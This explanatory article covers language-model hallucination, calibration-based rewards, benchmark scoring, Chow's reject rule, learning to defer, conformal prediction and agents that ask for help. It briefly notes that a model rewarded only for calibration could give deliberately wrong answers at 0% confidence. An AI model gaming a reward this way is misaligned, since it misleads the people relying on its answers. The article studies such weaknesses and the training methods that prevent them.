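The bound doesn't apply to all facts equally. Most published articles are mentioned many times online, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent references. Models must do so for another reason, such as having too little capacity to store all the titles. Models also don't have to invent answers to arithmetic problems, because arithmetic follows rules they can learn.

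A program would never hallucinate if it combined a calculator with a fixed list of answers and replied "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, likewise argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

### A reward for accurate confidence

A threshold produces a yes-or-no decision, but different uses call for different thresholds. If the model reports a confidence figure instead, whoever receives the answer can set the threshold. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this through reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

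The model reasons about a question, writes an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then receives:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. With 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is:

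p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² penalizes misreporting, and it is zero only when the stated confidence q equals the true chance p of being right. The average reward is then p². An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25, so the model still gains by choosing the answer more likely to be right.

Rewarding calibration alone would remove the incentive to answer correctly, because a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect calibration score. Damani and colleagues warn that two earlier training methods had this weakness.

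Some proper scoring rules would not work in place of the Brier score because they can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher score than a real attempt. The logarithmic rule, for example, penalises confident errors without limit. With it, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would on average gain 0.6 for correctness and lose 0.67 for uncertainty, even with perfectly accurate confidence, for a total of about −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds 1.

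### What the calibration reward changed

Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. They used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so low confidence was often warranted.

They compared the result with ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers. They also paired the ordinarily trained model with a second model of the same size, a classifier that estimated whether each answer was right. The last three columns are averages over six other question sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

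| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. It also improved discrimination, which was no better than chance after ordinary training.

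On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the ordinarily trained model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for trained confidence. A reviewer who only needed to rank those answers could have used the token probabilities. But the token probabilities were badly calibrated, and their AUROC fell to 0.60 on the other datasets.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write such an analysis lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Omitting the analysis from the calibration-trained model's response raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 but cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. That could be worthwhile for a developer who handles many requests.

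In a separate run on mathematics problems, the calibration reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. A variant first trained to imitate 500 examples of uncertainty analysis reached 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples.

An ECE of 0.21 on new tasks is still large. The model also gave high confidence to contradictory answers when it answered the same question several times. At most one of these answers could be right, so their confidences should have added up to no more than 100%. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar questions.

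### What models learn about their own accuracy

A model could learn to predict its own successes in several ways, and some would work better than others on a new subject. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated which ones models use. They trained ten open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and Mistral families to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about general science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without reasoning first.

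The experiment compared three quantities for each question:

- Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
- Consistency was how concentrated the model's probabilities were, whichever option they favoured. It was 0 if all the options were equally likely and 1 if a single option had all the probability.
- Trained confidence was the model's prediction of its accuracy, made before it answered.

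Accuracy and consistency can differ greatly. If a model assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the three others, its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88.

Yax and colleagues attached adapters and a linear probe to each model and trained both to make the probe's output match the model's accuracy as closely as possible. They tested the models on topics left out of training, so a model trained on other branches of medicine might face questions about ophthalmology. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy on the test questions rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The confidence estimates improved for every model on every set of questions.

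The researchers took the earlier confidence estimates from the models' words and the later ones from a probe. Probes often outperform stated confidence, so the rise from 0.04 to 0.73 combines the effect of training the model with the effect of reading its activations. A trained probe on an otherwise unchanged model would have been a fairer baseline, although the untrained probe that Yax and colleagues considered would only have produced arbitrary numbers.

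On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was appropriately high for most questions that the model answered correctly, but it was also high for many on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy was often lower.

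On arithmetic the pattern reversed, and confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions were much more like the training questions than the medical ones were, which suggested that familiarity made the difference. To check, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all the subjects. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence still followed accuracy on arithmetic but followed consistency on science and medicine. A question-by-question comparison also showed that confidence came closer to consistency the further a test question was in meaning from the training questions.

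Consistency is a signal available to a model on any question, and the models learned to use it early in training. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on familiar material. Yax and colleagues compare this accuracy tracking to what an outside observer learns from watching someone succeed and fail at particular topics.

On unfamiliar subjects, this kind of training seems to produce an estimate of how consistently the model would answer if asked the same question many times, and it takes less compute than repeating the question. The estimate is useful because competent models are usually right when they are consistent. But like repeated questioning, it misses errors the model makes consistently. A developer who wants trained confidence to catch such errors in tax law, for example, probably needs graded tax questions in the training data.

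The researchers used small models in this experiment and compressed them to save memory. Larger models that reason before they answer might learn something different. Even so, the finding would help explain why the ECE in Damani and colleagues' experiment rose from 0.03 on familiar questions to 0.21 on new ones.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and calibration

Some public tests now penalise wrong answers more than refusals. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions from technical fields. Version 1.1 has 3,000, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one and a refusal scores zero. The net score is reported on a scale from −100 to 100. This scoring matches a threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme.

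Artificial Analysis also publishes two rates with different denominators. Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. Hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not right, including refusals. It measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give a true one. The table shows three imaginary systems, each asked 100 questions.

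| Right / wrong / declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 60% | 30 of 40, or 75% | 30 of 90, or 33% | 30 |
| 50 / 10 / 40 | 50% | 10 of 50, or 20% | 10 of 60, or 17% | 40 |
| 90 / 8 / 2 | 90% | 8 of 10, or 80% | 8 of 98, or 8% | 82 |

The system with 90 right answers has the highest hallucination rate but the fewest wrong answers. It also has the lowest percentage of wrong answers among those it gives, which is the measure that would matter most to someone deciding whether to rely on a system's answers without checking them.

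None of these columns measures calibration, which requires a confidence for each answer and uses the number of answers at a given confidence level as its denominator. A system can decline at sensible times and still state misleading confidence percentages for the questions it answers.

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, mistakenly describes it as wrong answers divided by total answers. The article gives Google's older Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of total answers because they add up to more than 100%. The model was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives roughly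 the model's published net score of 13.

Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above 0. By September 2026, on the version before 1.1, Artificial Analysis reported net scores of 44 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, 67%. The gap between 67 and 43 implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. That would be a hallucination rate of about 73%, meaning that when it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer rather than declining.

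MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in the same results, at 1%. When it didn't produce a right answer, it almost always declined instead of giving a false one. That is good behaviour for a model that knows little, but it makes the hallucination rate a poor measure of usefulness.

Combining the two rates can also penalize a model for answering a question correctly instead of declining, which the net score doesn't do. The company's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the share of non-right responses that were not false a weight of 5%. Suppose a model gives 67 right answers, 24 wrong ones and 9 refusals. If it instead answered one of those 9 questions correctly, its hallucination rate would rise from 24 of 33 to 24 of 32, even though it gave no more wrong answers. The two measures' combined contribution to its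 index score would fall from 8.06 to 8.05 points.

### One score for every threshold

The Decision Index, also from Artificial Analysis, includes calibration directly. It mainly compares "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options and give each a probability. A company might use one to send customer complaints to the right team. According to Artificial Analysis's (2026) introduction to version 2 of the index, users typically act on such a model's answer if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise pass the case to a person or a more capable model.

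Most of the index uses a Decision Score, which for each question is:

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Here p is the model's probability for its chosen answer, and c is again 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This score is Damani and colleagues' reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A right answer scores at least 50 and a wrong one at most 50. Higher confidence raises the score if the answer is right and lowers it if the answer is wrong.

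According to Artificial Analysis, the score represents the payoff from answering above a threshold and passing the case on below it, averaged over every possible threshold. The connection with Kalai and colleagues' penalty takes three steps:

1. Multiply their points by 1 − t. A right answer is then worth 1 − t, a wrong one −t and a refusal 0, and the break-even point is still t.
2. A model with confidence p answers at every threshold below p. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns p − p²/2 and a wrong one −p²/2.
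3. Double both. The results are 1 − (1 − p)² and −p², which are exactly the rewards that Damani and colleagues used.

Their calibration reward is therefore equivalent to testing a model's decisions to answer or decline at all thresholds at once. This suits a developer who doesn't know which threshold each customer will choose. A customer who already knows that errors are very harmful would learn more from results at high thresholds alone.

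On version 2, released in November 2026, Nace AI's Drex Max v1.1 and Fastino Labs' GLiDE v1.2 had the highest scores among decision models, both 73. GLiDE was more accurate, averaging 60 on the accuracy measures against 58 for Drex Max, but Drex Max was very slightly ahead once calibration was included. Two general language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, scored higher, at 77 and 76, but were far slower and more expensive.

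Calibration made a bigger difference on a test with 1,500 business documents and research papers. A model passed a document only if it answered all 15 questions correctly, and its confidence was the product of its 15 probabilities. Clef passed 36% of the documents and Celeris-1.1 Decision passed 24%. But Celeris had a better Brier score (0.15, compared with 0.27 for Clef), so both had a Decision Score of about 54.5.

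A model that reported zero confidence for every answer would score 50, whatever its accuracy, because its users would pass every case on. By this measure, Clef and Celeris were only slightly more useful on these documents than such a model.

Another 15% of the index, which doesn't use the Decision Score, measures whether a model keeps the same answer and a similar probability when the options are reordered or the question is reworded. Baseten's Mammoth 27B scored 96 on this part, largely because it consistently chose "I don't know" with high confidence. Its refusals are therefore predictable, but a user would need the other parts of the index to find out how many of those questions it could have answered.

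## Deciding when a model should act, ask or hand over

A system with a usable confidence estimate still needs a rule for deciding whether to go ahead with its own answer, ask the user what they meant, or hand the case to a person or another system. The best choice depends on the consequences of errors and interruptions, so 90% confidence can justify acting in one task and handing over in another.

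### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, a paper on pattern recognition. The system may reject a case, meaning that it gives no answer, at a fixed cost. Let p be the probability that its best answer is right, L the cost of an error and r the cost of rejecting. Acting then costs (1 − p) × L on average, and rejecting costs r. The system should reject when:

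(1 − p) × L > r, or equivalently p < 1 − r/L

This picks the cheaper option in every case, so no other rule has a lower average cost, as long as p is correct.

If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for rejecting a case, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. For a yes-or-no question, it answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and rejects the case in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule doesn't require the exact probability. The system answers "yes" at both 88% and 96%, so an error in the confidence estimate does harm only if it puts a case on the wrong side of a threshold.

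When a model hands over a case, somebody usually still has to decide it, and that person can be wrong too. Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 4 and the reviewer errs 1% of the time. Handing over then costs 4 + 0.01 × 100 = 5 on average. If p is the probability that the model is right, acting costs (1 − p) × 100 on average, which is more than 5 whenever p is below 95%. If an error costs only 10, handing over costs 4.1 and the threshold falls to 59%. A single threshold for both drug doses and document tags would therefore be badly wrong for at least one of them.

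Suppose a model's stated confidence is 96% on cases where it is right 85% of the time. It acts because 96% is above the 95% threshold, and the expected loss is 15 per case, when a review would have cost 5. Underconfidence also wastes money. If a model's stated confidence is 90% on cases where it is right 99% of the time, each case is sent for review at a cost of 5, when the expected loss from acting would have been 1.

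*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results with them on remote-sensing images. The same idea would suit a language model that is overconfident about law but not about geography.

Some errors are also worse than others. In the medical example from Band and colleagues, treating for the likelier condition had an expected harm of 2, and treating for the less likely one had an expected harm of 0.8. If referring the patient to a specialist counts as a harm of 1, the doctor should treat for the less likely condition rather than refer. A system that compared referral only with treating for the most probable diagnosis would refer unnecessarily. The system has to find the action with the lowest expected harm first, and then compare it with handing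 over.

### When the reviewer also has weaknesses

When every review has the same cost, the system hands over the cases it is least sure about, but this is no longer right if the reviewer is better at some cases than others. The table uses the same costs as before, 100 for an error and 4 for a review.

| Kind of case | Model is right | Reviewer is right | Cost of acting | Cost of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
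| A | 70% | 60% | 30 | 44 |
| B | 85% | 99% | 15 | 5 |

The model should handle the A cases itself and hand over the B cases, even though it is less certain about A. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a medical example. A model that detects melanoma is poor at recognising a form without pigment, so it would normally pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty.

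In learning to defer, the model trains on the result of the whole system, including the decisions of whoever receives the cases it passes on. Ordinary rejection is provably the special case in which the receiver's expected loss is the same on every case.

Madras and colleagues tested this on criminal defendants' records, predicting who would reoffend, and on health insurance records, predicting whether a patient had other serious conditions. They had no real decision-makers, so they simulated them with a second model that received extra information. In one experiment they made this simulated expert unreliable on one group (younger defendants, or male patients) by reversing each of its predictions for that group with a probability of 30%. The simulated expert was then less accurate overall than the model that deferred to it.

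The best combination of model and expert was more accurate than either alone. The model learned to defer more cases from the group that the expert judged well and fewer from the other group. At any given rate of deferral, it was more accurate than a model trained with ordinary rejection. When the simulated expert was biased against a group, the model could compensate by deferring at different rates for different groups. Each simulated expert had one large weakness closely tied to age or sex, which is about the easiest kind for a model to learn. Real reviewers' weaknesses are probably harder to predict.

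Training a model together with its rule for deferring to an expert can work better than training the model first and adding the rule afterwards. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives an example in which the cases come from two groups, an expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and the model can only separate cases with a straight line. If the model is first trained on every case, and its confidence is then compared with a separate estimate of how often the expert is right, the line is a compromise between the groups and does badly on both. If the model and the rule are trained together, the model can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. Mozannar and Sontag expect the benefit to be largest when the model has limited capacity or data, so a very capable model may gain less from it.

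Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. During training, the model gets credit for the right answer, and also for "defer" whenever the expert was right. If there are two answers with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the expert is right 80% of the time, ideal training produces these scores:

- first answer: 0.7 / 1.8 = 0.39
- second answer: 0.3 / 1.8 = 0.17
- defer: 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.44

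"Defer" has the highest score, so the system hands over, which is correct because the expert's 80% chance of being right is higher than the model's 70%. The model's confidence in its first answer is 70%, not 0.39, and to recover it the developer has to divide 0.39 by the sum of the two answers' scores. This version ignores the cost of asking the expert, but Mozannar and Sontag note that this cost is easy to add. Training also needs examples of the expert's past decisions, which many organisations don't keep in a usable form.

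The receiver can also be another model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) studies systems that choose among several experts, each a person or a trained model with its own cost. Suppose the earlier example also includes a larger model that costs 0.5 to consult and errs 6% of the time. When an error costs 100, the larger model's expected cost, including errors, is 6.5, so the human reviewer is still the better choice at 5. When an error costs 10, the expected cost is 1.1 for the larger model and 4.1 for the reviewer. Because the larger model is the less expensive option in this case, the small model should hand over whenever its confidence is below 89%, rather than below 59% as it would with only the reviewer available.

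All these calculations need the reviewer's error rate on the cases the model would hand over, which are often harder than average. If a reviewer who errs on 1% of all cases errs on 10% of the ones handed over, review costs 14 instead of 5, and the threshold drops from 95% to 86%.

### The risk-coverage curve

People often can't put a number on the harm an error does, but they may know what error rate they could tolerate or how many cases their staff can review. A risk-coverage curve helps them set the threshold from either figure. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines coverage as the share of cases the system handles itself, and selective risk as the average loss on those cases. If every error counts as 1, selective risk is the error rate. The curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

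In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, a system's calibrated confidence is 99% on 400 cases, 96% on 300, 85% on 200 and 60% on 100. Each row of the table is a point on the curve. The last two columns add up the cost of the system's errors and the cost of handing over the cases it doesn't handle, using the costs from the first example.

| System acts at or above | Coverage | Errors in handled cases | Selective risk | Total cost if an error costs 100 | Total cost if an error costs 10 |
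|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 40% | 4 of 400 | 1.0% | 3,400 | 2,500 |
| 96% | 70% | 16 of 700 | 2.3% | 3,100 | 1,390 |
| 85% | 90% | 46 of 900 | 5.1% | 5,100 | 870 |
| 60% | 100% | 86 of 1,000 | 8.6% | 8,600 | 860 |

Chow's rule gives the rows with the lowest cost, 96% for the high error cost and 60% for the low one. The error counts come from the confidence figures alone, without any grading. Chow's paper made the general point that if a system's probabilities are correct, its error rate can be calculated from how often it rejects. If the confidence figures are miscalibrated, somebody has to grade a sample of cases to draw the curve.

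If the selective risk must be at most 2%, the best choice lies between the first two rows. The system handles all 400 cases at 99% and a random 200 of the 300 at 96%, making 12 errors in 600 cases. If staff must review no more than 200 cases, the system must handle 800. It takes the 700 most certain and half of those at 85%, making 31 errors, or 3.9%. Franc and colleagues prove that fixing a cost, a maximum risk or a minimum coverage always leads to the same form of rule, which accepts cases below some level of expected loss, rejects those above it and, if necessary, chooses at random among those exactly on it.

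A limit on average risk can let through individual cases that are riskier than the limit. The system met its 2% target while accepting 200 cases that each had a 4% chance of being wrong, because safer cases brought the average down. An organisation that won't tolerate a 4% risk on any one case needs a limit on each case, which Chow's rule provides.

The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the cases, so a developer with graded cases can set a good threshold even if the score is badly calibrated. No threshold helps if every case gets the same score, as happened when Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on mathematics problems.

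Researchers often summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, where lower is better. According to Franc and colleagues, this area is the expected selective risk when coverage is picked at random. In deployment, coverage isn't picked at random. If staff can review 20% of cases, the relevant comparison is the risk at 80% coverage, and the system with the smaller area may have the higher risk there.

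### When a question is worth asking

When a model is unsure what the user wants, a question is worth asking if the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than the trouble of answering it.

A user asks an AI system for last year's sales figures. The system estimates a 70% chance that the user means the calendar year and a 30% chance that they mean the financial year. A wrong guess wastes 20 minutes, and a question takes 2 minutes to answer. Guessing would waste an average of 6 minutes (0.3 × 20), so the system should ask. If the chance of the calendar year were 95%, guessing would waste an average of 1 minute, so the system should go ahead without asking. At 90%, guessing and asking would lose the same amount of time on average.

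Entropy, the measure of spread behind semantic entropy, can help a model choose which question to ask. By this measure, a question's value is the entropy over the user's possible meanings before the answer, minus the average entropy after it. With four equally likely meanings, the entropy is 2 bits. Asking "Do you mean the first one?" removes 0.81 bits on average. A yes-or-no question that separates two of the meanings from the other two removes 1 bit, and showing all four and asking the user to pick one removes all 2 bits.

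But entropy doesn't measure how much a doubt matters. Suppose the system also can't tell whether the user wants a blue chart or a green one. At 50% each, that is 1 bit of uncertainty, more than the 0.88 bits about the year. If changing the colour takes 1 minute, though, guessing wastes only half a minute on average, so the 2-minute question isn't worth asking. A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the system does in a way that matters. Lin and colleagues apply a similar test to interventions during an agent's run, considering whether a different step now would change the outcome as well as how likely the run is to fail.

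### Conformal prediction

Cost rules need correct probabilities. Conformal prediction works with any confidence score, however badly calibrated, and produces a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The commonest form, split conformal prediction, sets aside some labelled cases that played no part in training. With 99 such cases and a 10% error target, it works like this:

1. For each labelled case, take the model's confidence in the right answer and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little confidence.
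2. Sort the 99 scores and find the 90th smallest. The position comes from (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, rounded up if it isn't a whole number.
3. Say that this score is 0.82. For each new case, keep every answer to which the model gives a confidence of at least 1 − 0.82, or 18%.

If a model assigns probabilities of 55%, 30% and 15% to three possible answers, the set contains the first two. If the probabilities are 90%, 7% and 3%, the set contains only the first.

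This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 100th when all 100 scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it doesn't exceed the threshold and the set contains the right answer. The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to hold. A poor model produces larger sets, because it gives right answers low confidence, which raises the threshold.

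With a 10% target, the method needs at least nine labelled cases, and more are better. With only eight, the formula requires the 9th smallest of 8 scores, which doesn't exist, so the only safe set is one with every possible answer.

### A robot that asks for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should consult a person. In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Microwaving the metal bowl could start a fire.

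The KnowNo system has a language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds E for "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Scoring only the letter means that longer options don't get lower scores. KnowNo uses conformal prediction to decide which options to keep. If one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks a person to choose, and the person stops it if none is right.

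Errors add up over a task with several steps, so a separate guarantee on each step would not be enough. Ren and colleagues therefore score each labelled task by the model's lowest confidence in the right option at any step. If its confidence in the right options was 80%, 35% and 90% over three steps, the task's score is 35%. With a threshold set from these scores, the sets include the right option at every step in the chosen share of tasks.

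The researchers compared KnowNo with a robot that never asks for help and with a simpler method that adds options in order of probability until their combined probability passes a chosen level. They tuned the simpler method to produce the same rate of correct plans as KnowNo, so the two can be compared fairly by how often they asked for help. The robots sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target of 75% success, and did chores in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

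| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0 |

Asking for help nearly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, and KnowNo needed 14 percentage points less help than the simpler method in both settings. A person still had to help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. The researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions would ask less.

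In the kitchen, the plans met the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out a correct plan, and sometimes it couldn't. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the person's help is accurate.

Using a weaker language model made the system ask for help more often but did not lower the rate of correct plans. With GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content, the system asked for help in 86% of the kitchen tasks, and the rate of correct plans was still 87%. Labelling the 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. That is little work for a company with many identical robots, but more of a burden for one that changes its tasks every week.

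KnowNo asks for help whenever more than one option remains, whether a wrong choice could start a fire or the options differ only in which of two apples to pick up. It doesn't take into account how much harm a mistake would do compared with the burden of a question. A developer could use conformal prediction to find the plausible options and have the system ask only if choosing wrongly among them would matter, but the original guarantee would no longer hold.

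*LBAP* (2024), a later method for robot planners, is meant to reduce the number of questions by improving the confidence scores. It combines the language model's preferences with an estimate of whether each action is feasible. Better scores make the sets smaller without strengthening the guarantee.

Conformal prediction also works for long answers, where a set of alternatives would be awkward to read. The software splits each labelled answer into claims and finds the lowest confidence threshold that removes every false claim. It then chooses a threshold high enough for 90% of the labelled answers, and deletes claims that score below it from new answers. An answer with no claims left also counts as free of errors, so the guarantee is worth having only if enough useful claims remain.

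### What the guarantee covers

A 90% conformal guarantee is an average over cases like the labelled ones, so it does not mean that each case has a 90% chance. If 80% of instructions are clear and the prediction set contains the right answer for 98% of them, the average can be 90% even though the set contains the right answer for only 58% of the unclear ones. For a user who always gives unclear instructions, the set would contain the right answer only 58% of the time.

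A guarantee that the system's sets of options will contain the right answer 90% of the time doesn't apply separately to the cases it handles alone. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, 60 leave a single option, which is wrong in 10 of them, and the other 40 leave several options that always include the right one. The sets contain the right answer in 90 of the 100 cases, but the system is wrong in 10 of the 60 it handles alone, or 17%. Someone who wants to limit unsupervised errors needs to measure the error rate on those cases, called the selective risk, using graded cases.

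The average also covers the different sets of labelled cases a developer might collect, and some sets give a threshold that is too lenient. With 99 cases and a target error rate of 10%, the true success rate averages 90% across sets, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 86% for a particular set would not be unusual. Ren and colleagues corrected for this by aiming above their target, so that their 400 cases had a 99% chance of giving a threshold that met it. By their formula, a target success rate of 85% means aiming for about 89%.

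All of this requires new cases to come from the same source as the labelled ones, and the guarantee can fail on unfamiliar cases.

### Avoiding mistakes that nobody can undo

Chow's rule assigns a penalty to every error and minimizes the average penalty, which makes sense only if the system survives to make many decisions. A self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues have studied whether a learning system can avoid such errors by asking for help.

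Most learning algorithms with proven performance guarantees try every action and observe the results. Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why this can't work when a mistake can be permanent. An agent has two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell which is which without trying one.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) add a mentor who shows the agent what to do when asked. The goal is to keep the total chance of catastrophe close to the mentor's while asking less often over time. The total matters because small risks accumulate. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps.

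Their first result is that, in general, any agent that asks at a falling rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where the right action in one gives no clue to the right action in another. An agent that asks too rarely never asks in most of the regions, so it has to guess there.

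The positive result needs the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern that the agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The algorithm then does the following at each step:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If even that one is too different, the agent asks the mentor and does as shown.
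4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, so that it keeps learning.

The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how bad each one can be. With a suitable definition of "too different", the total harm from mistakes and the share of steps on which the agent asks both go to zero as its running time grows.

Avoiding catastrophe isn't enough if the agent achieves nothing. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents whose actions change their later situations and who also have to earn reward. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, with no restarts, while its rate of asking falls to zero. The proof relies on these assumptions:

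- A mentor is available at every step. The agent ends up about as good as the mentor, so an unsafe mentor means an unsafe agent.
- An action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, should carry similar risks.
- The agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are.
- It observes its whole situation and knows what kinds of policy the mentor might follow, and that collection of policies is simple enough to learn.

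The algorithm is also far from practical use. The bound on questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, the bound allows an agent that takes a million steps to ask on about 3% of them if n is 1. That rises to 53% with 10 dimensions and 93% with 100. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions.

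*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), by Liaw and Plaut, removes the mentor, so the agent can only act or abstain. Abstaining is always safe, but the agent gets no reward and learns nothing from it. The agent starts with situations close to its training, where it knows that acting is rewarded, and tries less familiar ones only within a limited distance. It stops acting in any region where the results are bad. This method works only if the reward can't drop suddenly as situations become less familiar.

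*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's account of his research plans, describes a test of the idea in a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, because it had learned to reach the wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor and compared several ways of deciding when it should do so.

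None of the methods had more than moderate success. Two of the best-known kinds of detector for unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability, and in the other it asked with a fixed probability at every step. The second works because an agent stuck at the wall takes many steps, so it eventually asks. If reaching the wall had killed the agent, help would have come too late. These results are troubling for the theory, which assumes that the agent recognises unfamiliar situations perfectly.

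Recognising risk may be easier for language models. Plaut also reports a test of 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools, in which the prompt told the model to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Another language model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by 0.03. A prompt that just mentioned the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment didn't test a prompt that asked for safe behaviour without mentioning quitting, so part of the gain may have come from the reminder to be careful.

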